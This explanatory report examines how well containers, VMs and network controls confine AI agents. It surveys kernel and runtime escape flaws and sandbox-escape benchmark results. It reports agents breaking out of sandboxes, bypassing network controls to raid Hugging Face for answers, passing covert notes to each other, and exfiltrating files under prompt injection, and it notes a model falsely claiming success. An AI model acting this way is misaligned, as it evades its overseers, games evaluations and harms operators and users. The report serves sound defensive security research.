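# Can containers and GPU sharing safely confine autonomous AI agents?

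## What does it take to confine an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. For a coding agent, the main tool is usually a shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system. *Sandlock* (2026) describes agents using the shell to edit files, install packages, run tests and call network services. According to *ContractWarden* (2026), a single accepted tool call may start a shell, then interpreters, compiled programs and other processes that interact directly with the operating system, so a check on the first call misses most of what follows.

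Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The sandbox is usually a container, which gives a group of processes a restricted view of the system, or a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several sandboxes often share one physical machine and its graphics processors (GPUs). Containers and VMs predate AI agents, and it is an open question how well they confine a program that searches for a way out.

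Developers usually sandbox an agent to limit the damage it can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the harm one failure could do, its "blast radius". Training reduces the likelihood, while a sandbox caps the harm. The danger may come from a careless or malicious user, or from an outsider who plants instructions in a file or web page that the model then follows (prompt injection). It may also come from the model itself, as Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Human supervision is a weak substitute for a sandbox, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving that agent a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside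 address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates confining an agent from alignment, which means making models act as people intend. Even an aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if the system around it allows it, and a system that blocks the action will stop a hijacked model too.

### An agent that looks for openings

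A faulty program runs into a weakness in its sandbox by accident. Its operator can also study the code beforehand and grant only the permissions it needs. An agent's commands do not exist until the model generates them, so the operator has to guess which permissions the agent will need.

A human intruder also differs from an agent in having to break in first. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, point out that an agent's developers let it run code from the start, so the only question is whether it can get out. They put models in containers with planted weaknesses and asked them to read a file outside. Many attempts cost about one dollar. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) available to each attempt. The models also found four routes that the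 designers had not intended.

A technical report by OpenAI shows the same traits outside a test built to measure them. In July 2026, agents in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past their network controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the evaluation's tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents therefore probed most on tasks they could not solve in the intended way. They could also be more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Agents posted credentials and findings for others to use, so parallel runs were not independent, and one success could help all of them. Human attackers share discoveries too, but they tire and have to divide their attention.

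Not every agent is so persistent. In tests by Marchand and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failed runs, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never did. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for its evaluations. It later found that the software and standing instructions of its ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but a prompt injection or a change of instructions might undo that reduction. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for confining rogue agents, therefore treats the agent as potentially malicious and enforces every rule outside the environment in which the agent runs.

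### Escapes, leaks and granted access

Confinement fails in more than one way, and the remedies differ. In an escape, code inside a sandbox gains the power to act outside it. *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, published by the open-source sandbox project gVisor, uses the word for flaws that let arbitrary code run on the host, the machine and operating system on which sandboxes run. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained full administrative control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. When the second agent tried to reach the internet, a separate network control blocked it, and the agent had to find another flaw to get past that control.

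A leak occurs when information crosses a boundary but no code does. In May 2026, OpenAI agents in separate containers began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. In one of the first notes, an agent asked whether any other agent had a certain database file. The agents wrote these notes using credentials that OpenAI had issued for installing packages, without exploiting any vulnerability.

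The third failure is harm through deliberately granted access. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, runs code in a VM whose network rules permit traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to function. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was permitted. A stronger VM would not have prevented this. Anthropic instead narrowed the permission, so the filter now passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token.

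*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent a confused deputy, because it stays within its authority while serving someone who has none. The paper, which presents a system that monitors what agents do to files and networks, distinguishes confinement from authorization. Confinement ensures that every effect leaves the sandbox through a monitor, and authorization decides which effects the monitor should release. The notes in the package service are a borderline case between a leak and a misuse of granted access, because OpenAI had given the agents the credentials but had not meant them to talk to each other.

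### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) first posed this question in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asking how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service written by someone else. The service could leak the data by saving it in a file for its owner to collect, sending its owner a message, or encoding a few bits in the bill. It could also open and close a file in a pattern, if another program can tell whether the file is in use, or vary how hard it works the machine, so that a program running alongside can read a message in the system's changing speed. The last method is slow and noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code can make it reliable as long as the effect is not zero.

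Lampson sorted these paths into three groups. Storage channels are places the confined program can write to and an outsider can read from. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry some information but can carry more. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information. A covert channel needs two cooperating programs, whereas in a side channel an observer infers something about a program that is not trying to send anything.

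Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical, because even an innocuous request to the operating system can carry a signal. A weaker rule lets the program call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The supervisor, now a kernel or hypervisor, cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. The supervisor would enforce this where necessary by slowing the program down or generating meaningless disk activity. Because this could greatly reduce performance, a customer might prefer to limit the rate of a covert channel and accept some leakage.

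Lampson assumed that designers already knew well enough how to prevent unauthorised access, and the escapes of 2026 are evidence against that. His warning that a supervisor implements more kinds of storage than its designers notice has held up. In early July OpenAI restricted what agents could do with its package service, and within days agents had found a different place in such a service to leave messages. Crowell, Ng and colleagues add in later work that ordinary code analysis does not easily find every channel. Lampson's problem also concerns only secrecy, whereas an agent's operator has to worry about damage too.

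### The layers, from the inside out

The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that a sandboxed program can reach and might exploit. Each layer of isolation is meant to shrink that surface, but depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

The innermost layer is the process, a running program with its own memory. Process isolation arose with timesharing, when several users' programs first shared one computer. Its main purpose was utility, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Processes cannot read each other's memory, so they exchange data through explicit channels such as files. They share the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. An agent that runs as an ordinary process can normally open any file its user can open.

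A container restricts a program but still runs it on the host's kernel. On Linux, namespaces make it appear to processes that they have their own isolated instance of a global resource, according to the Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* page. Control groups cap the use of processor time and memory. Filters block some system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. The kernel itself enforces all these restrictions, which is why gVisor's developers describe the program inside as "only one system call away from host compromise". They offer a rival product, but *Tracekit Box* (2026), which uses a different method, likewise treats a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them. Filters suit agents poorly, because a filter loose enough for any program an agent might write leaves most of the kernel exposed. Configuration mistakes can also break a container's isolation, even when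 the kernel has no flaw.

A user-space kernel such as gVisor acts as a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. When a program requests its process number, gVisor intercepts the call and returns the number from its own table, so the call never reaches the host. For some other requests, gVisor makes its own calls to the host from a short permitted list. An intruder would have to defeat both kernels, which share no code. The substitute limits compatibility because a program cannot use any kernel feature that gVisor has not rebuilt. gVisor also does not stop side channels in the processor.

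An agent that takes over the whole kernel of a virtual machine (VM) is still inside the VM, because the kernel belongs to the VM. The processor's virtualisation features separate the VM from the host, and a hypervisor, the host software that runs VMs, provides its devices. Those devices are the main software route out, and microVMs have very few of them. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that virtualisation hardware does not make a system safe by itself, because the code that simulates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. According to *ClawLess* (2026), a hardware boundary also prevents agents from doing tasks that involve the host.

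Running an agent on a separate physical machine removes the shared processor and hypervisor, along with the side channels that run through them. The machine still needs a system to start jobs and collect results, and a useful agent generally needs a network.

The outermost layer is network controls, which govern egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, often through an intermediary that checks each destination. Agents have good reasons to contact model providers, package registries and documentation sites, but each of these services adds to the attack surface. OpenAI set its network boundary separately from its containers and gave agents an internal package service so that they would not need the public one. The agents reached the internet mainly through zero-days in that service, which are vulnerabilities its maintainers did not know about. Data can also leave through a service without flaws.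 Anthropic warns in its coding agent's documentation that any sandbox with network egress can leak what the agent can read.

| Layer | What the agent's code still shares or reaches | What must be free of exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Host kernel, the user's files and network | Kernel, file permissions |
| Container | Host kernel | Kernel, container software, configuration |
| User-space kernel | A short list of host kernel calls, processor | Either the substitute kernel or the host code behind those calls; processor |
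| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, simulated devices, processor | Hypervisor, device code, processor |
| Separate machine | Management systems, network | Management systems, network services |
| Network controls | Every permitted service | Filter, its rules, the permitted services |

This order may not apply to code that uses a GPU. The GPU's driver and memory may serve the host and several tenants (users or workloads on the same hardware) at once, so a boundary that confines ordinary code may not confine code that uses the GPU.

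### Which boundary, against which agent?

A claim that a sandbox is secure means little unless it specifies the boundary, the agent being confined, the length of time, and the services the agent can reach. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM design for Apple computers, points out that whether one kind of isolation is stronger than another can depend on the threat model, the set of attacks a defender assumes.

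Published designs assume very different attacks, so a design that meets one paper's standard could fail another's. *Sandlock* trusts the host's kernel and does not cover attacks that exploit kernel vulnerabilities. Hempel and colleagues leave out escapes from the isolation layer because they study what an agent does with the access it has. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent already controls the kernel of its VM and may be colluding with a malicious host. They still trust the processor and its firmware, and they acknowledge that some covert channels remain.

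The same four conditions help explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a filter it had built itself. Six months later Abdollahi and colleagues concluded from recent incidents that existing isolation is not sufficient. Anthropic was describing commercial products with their safeguards on. The incidents included one at OpenAI, in which a research prototype worked on hacking tasks, some of them probably impossible, with its safeguards off. It had a very large reasoning budget and could reach a vulnerable package service. A container that is adequate for a commercial product may be inadequate for a prototype running under those conditions.

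## Why do containers get broken out of?

A container starts as an ordinary process on the host. A program called a container runtime gives the process its own view of files, users and network, removes powers it should not have, and then starts the requested software inside. Docker, the best-known container software, uses a runtime called runc, as do many installations of Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Once the software is running, the host's kernel enforces the restrictions. An escape can therefore exploit the operator's settings, an error in the runtime, or a flaw in the kernel.

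### Configuration mistakes

Linux has no single feature called a container. Dixon's *Linux containers in 500 lines of code* describes several overlapping mechanisms whose boundaries are hard to identify. An operator can turn one off while the others keep working, so a container with a serious security gap runs its software as well as a secure one.

Some of these gaps come from excess privileges. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator's account, into separate permissions called capabilities, and Docker normally removes most of them from a container. Docker's "privileged" mode restores them all and gives the container access to the host's devices. Developers use this mode because some software, including tools that run containers inside containers, may not work without it.

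Other gaps come from an exposed control socket. Docker runs as a background service with root privileges and receives commands through a socket, a connection point for programs. Developers sometimes pass this socket into a container so that software inside can start more containers. Docker runs those commands on the host, so anyone who can reach the socket has roughly the same power as the host's administrator.

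Writable host folders are a subtler risk. A coding agent often has to edit a project on the developer's machine, so the operator gives the container write access to the project folder. If that folder also holds files that host programs later run or use as configuration, the agent can act on the host just by editing them.

In all these cases the software works as its makers intended, so operators can't expect a patch or a security advisory, and the remedy is to remove the permission. Marchand and colleagues, who built such mistakes into their benchmark SandboxEscapeBench, estimated that a security professional would need less than half an hour to exploit them. They also describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model, while taking a hacking test, found that the test's host had exposed its Docker control interface by mistake. The model used the interface to start containers and read protected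 files. Criminals search the internet for the same mistake. In October 2019, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described a worm, Graboid, that had spread to more than 2,000 unsecured Docker hosts and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

### Flaws in the runtime

A container runtime usually has root privileges on the host, but it also has to prepare the container's file system, whose contents may come from an untrusted source. Malicious contents can cause the runtime to do things on the host that whoever supplied them could not do directly.

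In February 2019 runc's maintainers disclosed a publicly recorded vulnerability, CVE-2019-5736, that let a malicious container overwrite the runc program on the host and so run code there as root. The maintainers changed runc to work from a protected copy of itself, and Docker released a corrected version the same day. An operator could trigger the flaw by starting a container from a hostile image (the packaged file system that a container starts from) or by entering a running container that an attacker had already altered. Software that runs AI agents often enters a running container every time the model issues a command, as the test software of Marchand and colleagues does.

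The security company Snyk published four more flaws on 31 January 2024 under the name "Leaky Vessels". One was in runc, which could leave a new container with access to the host's file system. The other three were in BuildKit, the component that builds images for Docker. They allowed a hostile build to reach host files, delete them, or run with unauthorized privileges. Version 1.1.12 of runc and version 0.12.5 of BuildKit fixed the flaws.

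In November 2025, Sarai (2025) announced another three runc flaws on behalf of the project in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. He warned that each could lead to a full escape, because an attacker could get around runc's limits on writing to files that control the kernel. The maintainers fixed the flaws with more than 20 patches, which they released for three versions of runc at once.

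This history suggests that runtime flaws are hard to remove for good. Ubuntu noted in *USN-7851-1* (2025) that one of the 2025 flaws existed because the fix for a 2019 flaw was incomplete. The maintainers had known such an attack was possible, had discussed it at conferences, and were still working on a more thorough defence when others reported the flaw. Sarai described all three 2025 flaws as logic errors that are very easy to make, and found similar ones in two other runtimes, crun and youki. NVIDIA's add-on for containers that use GPUs has also had escape flaws.

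An attacker can exploit the 2025 flaws only by influencing how a container starts, in particular which files and folders the runtime attaches to it. An agent that can only run commands inside an existing container can't do this, but one that is allowed to build images may be able to, because Sarai warned that the recipe for an image is enough to exploit the flaws. Building images is a normal part of software development, so an operator could easily grant this permission without seeing it as a security decision.

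### Flaws in the shared kernel

Containers share the host's kernel, so a program that takes control of the kernel can remove every restriction on itself, however carefully the operator configured the container.

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), a Linux kernel flaw made public in October 2016, let ordinary users change files they had permission only to read. It was a race condition, an error that occurs when two simultaneous operations interfere with each other. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2007, and attackers were using it before a fix existed. Researchers soon showed that it could also let a program escape from a container. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, wrote in the note accompanying the fix that he had tried to repair the same bug eleven years earlier and had done it badly.

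Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) had much the same effect through an unrelated error. Max Kellermann discovered it while investigating log files that kept getting corrupted. The kernel's maintainers released fixed versions on 23 February 2022, and Kellermann published the details on 7 March. Researchers again turned the flaw into a container escape. Such flaws endanger containers because the kernel keeps recently used files in memory and can serve the same copy to many programs. A change made inside one container may affect a program outside it.

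In 2026 researchers found several more flaws of this kind. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) became public on 29 April. It affected every mainstream distribution (packaged version) of Linux with a kernel built since 2017, according to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026). Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code, followed on 7 May. Researchers then found two more, Fragnesia and DirtyClone, in some of the same components.

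It is less certain how easily these flaws let a program escape a container. Ubuntu warned in *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) that Dirty Frag "may" help a program escape, but said that nobody had yet published an exploit that did so. It described Copy Fail and DirtyClone in the same way. The evidence is firmer for CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already released. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* that the security company DepthFirst had demonstrated a full escape, in which an unprivileged process in a container gained root privileges on the host. One of OpenAI's agents also broke out of a container through a kernel flaw during the company's July incident.

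Many of these flaws were old when researchers found them. SCTPhantom, which can also let a program escape a container, had been in the kernel for 18 years, according to *18 лет в ядре Linux* (Antipov, 2026). Copy Fail and Dirty COW were each about nine years old. During those years, even a fully updated machine was vulnerable to anyone who knew of the flaw.

### What hardening changes

Hardening means removing privileges and features that a program does not need. The simplest measure is to run containerized software as an ordinary user. By default, root inside a Docker container is the same user as root on the host, though with fewer capabilities, so a flaw in the container's isolation can expose host files that only root may change. According to Sarai, running without root blocks two of the three runc flaws of 2025. It does much less against kernel flaws such as Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and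 CVE-2026-80521, which an ordinary user can exploit.

A user namespace gives a container its own set of user IDs, so that root inside the container corresponds to an ordinary user outside. Software written to run as root still works but has no special rights over the host's files. A correctly configured user namespace blocked the 2019 runc flaw and the same two 2025 flaws. The third 2025 flaw let attackers misuse runc's own privileges, so restricting the contained program was not enough. Sarai recommended guarding against it with "rootless" containers, in which the runtime also runs without root privileges.

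User namespaces can also make an escape easier. A process that creates one gains root-like powers within it, such as the ability to configure a private network. Those powers let it run kernel code that only an administrator could previously reach, and a mistake in that code affects the whole machine. OpenNET's *Опасные уязвимости в ядре Linux, KVM, Exim, Unbound, Ghostscript и Suricata* (2026) covers four kernel flaws from September 2026, all now fixed, that gave an ordinary user root's powers. Three required either the ability to create user namespaces or an administrator's permission over the network. Dixon quotes a 2016 paper by the security company NCC Group that attributed several serious vulnerabilities to user namespaces and the large amount of new code behind them. According to iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, using user namespaces to make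 up for kernel flaws may make the situation worse.

An operator can avoid part of this conflict by placing a container in a user namespace and forbidding the software inside to create new ones, which Docker's system-call filter does by default. The operator then gets the reduced privileges and exposes less of the extra code. Forbidding ordinary users to create user namespaces anywhere on the host is a blunter measure. It has a drawback because rootless containers depend on these namespaces, as Mascellino notes in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026).

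System-call filters reduce the kernel's attack surface by blocking some of the requests that programs can make to it. After the Copy Fail flaw became public, CERT-EU advised operators to block one rarely needed type of request in all containers, and expected this to stop Copy Fail even on kernels without the fix. A filter protects against an unknown flaw only if it already blocks the request used to exploit it, and it cannot block requests that most programs need. CVE-2026-80521, for example, is in a basic service that programs on the same machine use to exchange data, and ordinary containers can reach it.

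Operators can also make files read-only, which stops an agent from changing files in shared host folders or replacing programs inside its own container. But the kernel enforces this restriction, and Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail all let attackers write to read-only files. AppArmor and SELinux add further access rules within the kernel. They would have blocked some of the 2025 runc attacks on their own, but one of the three runc flaws let an attacker bypass them.

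### Is a patched, well-configured container enough?

People who maintain container software say that most escapes depend on poor settings or missing updates. In its documentation, Docker describes its containers as quite secure by default, especially when the processes inside run without privileges. Sarai pointed out that the 2025 runc attacks could not work against operators who avoided images from unknown or unverified sources.

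The record supports this reply for configuration mistakes, since a well-configured container has none by definition. It also offers considerable support for runtime flaws, since user namespaces would have stopped several of them before anyone discovered them. However, maintainers disagree on what counts as well configured. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat an escape from one as a security flaw. Docker does not use user namespaces by default, so a container that meets Docker's standard could fail LXC's.

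The reply is weaker for kernel flaws. Dirty Pipe supports it, because corrected kernels were available 12 days before Kellermann published the flaw. But good settings did little against several other flaws, and updates could not help while a flaw was still unknown. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added three kernel flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as Arghire reported in *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

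Sarai's advice about unknown images assumes the operator can choose software from people they trust. But an agent writes new programs as it works, so its operator is always running untrusted code, even when the image came from a reliable source. Protection against "most attacks" is also a weak assurance when an agent can try many, since only one needs to succeed.

### From a public fix to a running machine

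Even when a fix exists, it takes several steps to reach the machines that need it. The kernel's maintainers first publish a correction to the main version of Linux. Each distributor then adapts it to the older versions its customers run, tests the result and releases a package. Finally, the operator installs the package and restarts the machine. Because the correction is public from the first step, anyone can study it and work out the flaw before most machines are fixed. The table shows how long these steps took for three of the 2026 flaws.

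| Flaw | First public trace | Wider publicity | Ubuntu's kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Fix in main kernel, 1 April | Disclosure and exploit, 29 April | No fix on 30 April; fix for one Microsoft Azure kernel on 16 June |
| DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503) | Vulnerability record, 23 May | Research published, 25 June | First fixes on 2 June; three oldest releases still affected on 1 July; notice for an Azure kernel on 12 August |
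| CVE-2026-80521 | Fix in main kernel, 6 August | Exploit, 22 September | Versions 24.04 and 26.04 still vulnerable on 23 September |

The dates for DirtyClone come from Stanescu (2026), *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available*, and OSV's *USN-8635-1* (2026). The June date for Copy Fail comes from GCVE's *usn-8440-1* (2026). The delay differs greatly even within one distribution, because Ubuntu maintains many variants of the kernel, including separate ones for cloud providers. An operator who reads that Ubuntu has fixed a flaw still has to check whether the fix covers the kernel on a particular machine. Severity ratings can also mislead. According to Whittaker, CVE-2026-80521 scored 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high, but Ubuntu gave it only medium priority.

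Ubuntu installs security updates automatically within about a day of their release, but a machine keeps running its old kernel until its operator restarts it, as Stanescu explains in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). Restarting a host interrupts every container on it, so operators have a reason to wait.

Runtime fixes can reach users faster. Sarai's team told vendors about the 2025 flaws privately on 16 October and published them on 5 November, when Ubuntu had already released its fix. But the new version of runc broke things that had worked before, and Ubuntu had to issue a second update on 24 November, which it described in *USN-7851-2* (2025). Experiences like this make operators cautious about installing updates immediately. Some wait far too long. In 2021, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that Microsoft's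 Azure Container Instances, a service that runs customers' containers, still used a version of runc from 2016. They escaped their own container through the 2019 flaw, which had been fixed more than two years earlier, and then gained control of a cluster that ran other customers' containers.

Sometimes the public learns of a flaw before any fix exists. On 20 and 21 October 2026, reports of six Linux flaws reached public mailing lists, one with a working exploit. Mascellino reported that several still had no fix in any released kernel when the security company Sysdig analysed them on 24 October. Operators can sometimes disable the affected component until a fix arrives. Ubuntu did this for Copy Fail on the day of disclosure, at the risk of breaking programs that relied on the kernel for encryption. Doing the same for Dirty Frag could disable some private network connections. iximiuz Labs goes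 further and advises operators to stop running untrusted software on a shared kernel at all, because such flaws are so frequent.

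## How often do AI agents escape containers in tests?

A flaw in a container endangers an operator only if the agent inside can find and use it. In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published SandboxEscapeBench to measure that ability. Of its 18 scenarios, four involve orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight involve the runtime and its settings, and six involve the kernel. The planted weaknesses include an exposed Docker control socket, two runc flaws, Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe.

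### How the test works

The researchers ran each container inside a VM and put a secret string, the "flag", in a file on the VM. A model that broke out of the container could read the flag but was still inside the VM, so its escape did no harm. To pass, the model had to submit the exact string. A looser rule would have misled the researchers, because some models falsely claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 86.7% of its failed attempts.

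Reading a file on the host requires less access than controlling the host. At least one of the planted weaknesses lets a program read the host's files but not, by itself, run code there, so that scenario is closer to a leak than to a full escape.

The prompt told each model that it was in a container and had to get out, that it was helping an ethical security company, and that it could do anything the challenge required. The model did not know which weakness the container had. In most scenarios it had root privileges inside the container, and it had internet access but no search tool. No system monitored for attacks.

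An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional familiar with container escapes. Level 1 scenarios should take less than ten minutes and level 5 scenarios one to two hours. Two more experts rated the scenarios independently, and no two ratings of the same scenario differed by more than two levels.

### Results for models from 2025

The researchers first tested nine models, giving each five attempts at every scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the overall success rates, which the paper gives for only five of the models.

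| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

The largest models did well at levels 1 and 2, which consist of configuration mistakes such as privileged mode and writable host folders. At level 3, which includes the runc flaws and Dirty Pipe, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Smaller models could often exploit the simplest mistakes, but did much worse when they had to adapt an existing exploit or carry out several steps in order.

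### What a score near one half means

An overall rate of 49% does not mean that Opus 4.5 had an even chance of escaping from any given container. The 18 scenarios are unevenly spread across the levels, and the model's results at each level were very different. Its successes can be worked out from the published percentages:

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
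| Level 3 | 7 | 35 | 14 |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 90 | 44 (49%) |

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. If the test had included six more easy scenarios and the model had solved them all, its score would have risen to 62% with no change in its ability. The results at each difficulty level are more useful to an operator. The model almost always escaped containers that had a simple configuration mistake, but it never escaped through the hardest flaws.

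Even the 40% at level 3 may average very different results across scenarios. Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5, which would fit if the model solved 10 of the 18 scenarios at least once. In that case, it solved four of the seven level 3 scenarios, usually more than once, and never solved the other three. Repeated attempts would then help a lot against some flaws and hardly at all against others.

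### Larger budgets, hints and unplanned routes

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens added about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. This is an average across scenarios. Some seem to require a minimum amount of work, so one long attempt is more useful than several short ones. In others, successful attempts varied widely in length, and many short attempts may work just as well. At about one dollar per attempt, an attacker could afford either approach. Marchand and colleagues warn operators not to conclude that a container has no weakness when a model fails on a small budget.

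In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models succeeded much faster with this hint, which suggests that they otherwise spend much of their early effort finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. An agent with web access might find similar hints in public security advisories, so a test without a search tool may understate its abilities.

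The researchers had not planned four of the escape routes. Two used default login credentials in the VM software, and the other two exploited a different kernel flaw from the intended one. In one of the kernel escapes, Opus 4.5 recognised that the container's old kernel was vulnerable to Dirty COW. The researchers closed all four routes. Since security specialists left these gaps while building a containment test, an ordinary development team is likely to leave some too.

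### Why did GPT-5.2 score lower than GPT-5?

GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 but had a lower success rate, 27% compared with 50%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but they lacked the training details to check this.

The records also support another explanation, that GPT-5.2 was more likely to refuse the task. It refused 4 of the 18 scenarios in its first reply. About 46% of its attempts contained language resembling a refusal, often a statement that it would not continue without proof of authorisation. When it gave up early, it sometimes asserted that escape was impossible. The paper's appendix attributes a large share of the failures among the affected GPT models to such refusals.

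The fall is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 was less able to escape. A different prompt, or a version of the model with fewer safeguards, might have scored higher. A low score on a test like this shows only the minimum a model can do, because the model may not have used its full ability.

### The benchmark's rerun on 2026 models

Within two months of publication, the researchers tested several newer models and revised the paper. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The new model solved every scenario at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. The public benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish between the strongest models, although *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions a private set of scenarios that the AI Security Institute keeps for its own tests.

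Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts (84%). Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in roughly two thirds of theirs, with 30 to 32 failures each.

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. The higher limit may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the three other new models had the same limit as Mythos Preview and did considerably worse.

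In the longer attempts, models also sometimes failed in a new way, by crashing their own sandbox while trying an exploit, which left them unable to continue. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31. Most of the crashes disabled only the container or the software around it, but in 18 cases across the newer models the outer VM also stopped responding. The models had not escaped from the VM, but crashing it can still interrupt other work running there.

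Marchand and colleagues counted crashes as failures because, in real use, a crash would end the attempt and probably attract attention. That is reasonable if someone is watching. But if the operator's software restarts a broken container and lets the agent continue, a crash may hardly hinder the agent, and the 84% could understate the risk.

### Does a container without a planted weakness hold?

SandboxEscapeBench shows that agents can exploit neglected containers, but it does not measure how often they escape patched and carefully configured ones. Its researchers planted every intended weakness and took each one from public documentation, so a model's training data may have included a description of the flaw or even a working exploit.

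Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* describes a smaller benchmark that does include an escape challenge in a default Docker container with no deliberate weakness. Eight of its 15 challenges test escapes, three test whether an agent can get data past network restrictions, and four test whether it can find hidden credentials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not escape from the default container, though it succeeded in five of the other seven escape challenges. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a single challenge with a 2025 model.

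SandboxBench defines escape more strictly, requiring the agent to write to the host as well as read from it. But its prompts also provided more help, including hints about techniques. With that help, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, passed as many of the seven challenges with planted weaknesses as GPT-5 did. Weak models can evidently exploit simple configuration mistakes too, so an operator can't make up for such mistakes by choosing a less capable agent.

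The benchmark's overall score, 11 out of 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is less informative. The model failed one credential challenge because the service it was supposed to find did not exist in the test. An agent can also pass the three tests of network restrictions without bypassing the restrictions, because the scoring software only checks whether a secret appears in the agent's output, and the agent can read that secret from a file inside its container.

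Edera also tried the scenarios from SandboxEscapeBench. It sells a product that runs each container in a small VM with its own kernel, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary containers fail. According to Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, the product blocked 16 of the 18 attacks and reduced the effect of one more. The remaining attack succeeded because the operator had given the container access to the host's files, which a separate kernel does not prevent.

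Edera tested only 14 of the scenarios on a live system and judged the other four from the product's design. It also appears to have carried out the attacks itself, so its claim that the models' escape rate would fall from about 50% to zero is a projection. Edera says in its headline that language models "escaped Docker 18 times", but the two models it names, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, never solved the five hardest scenarios.

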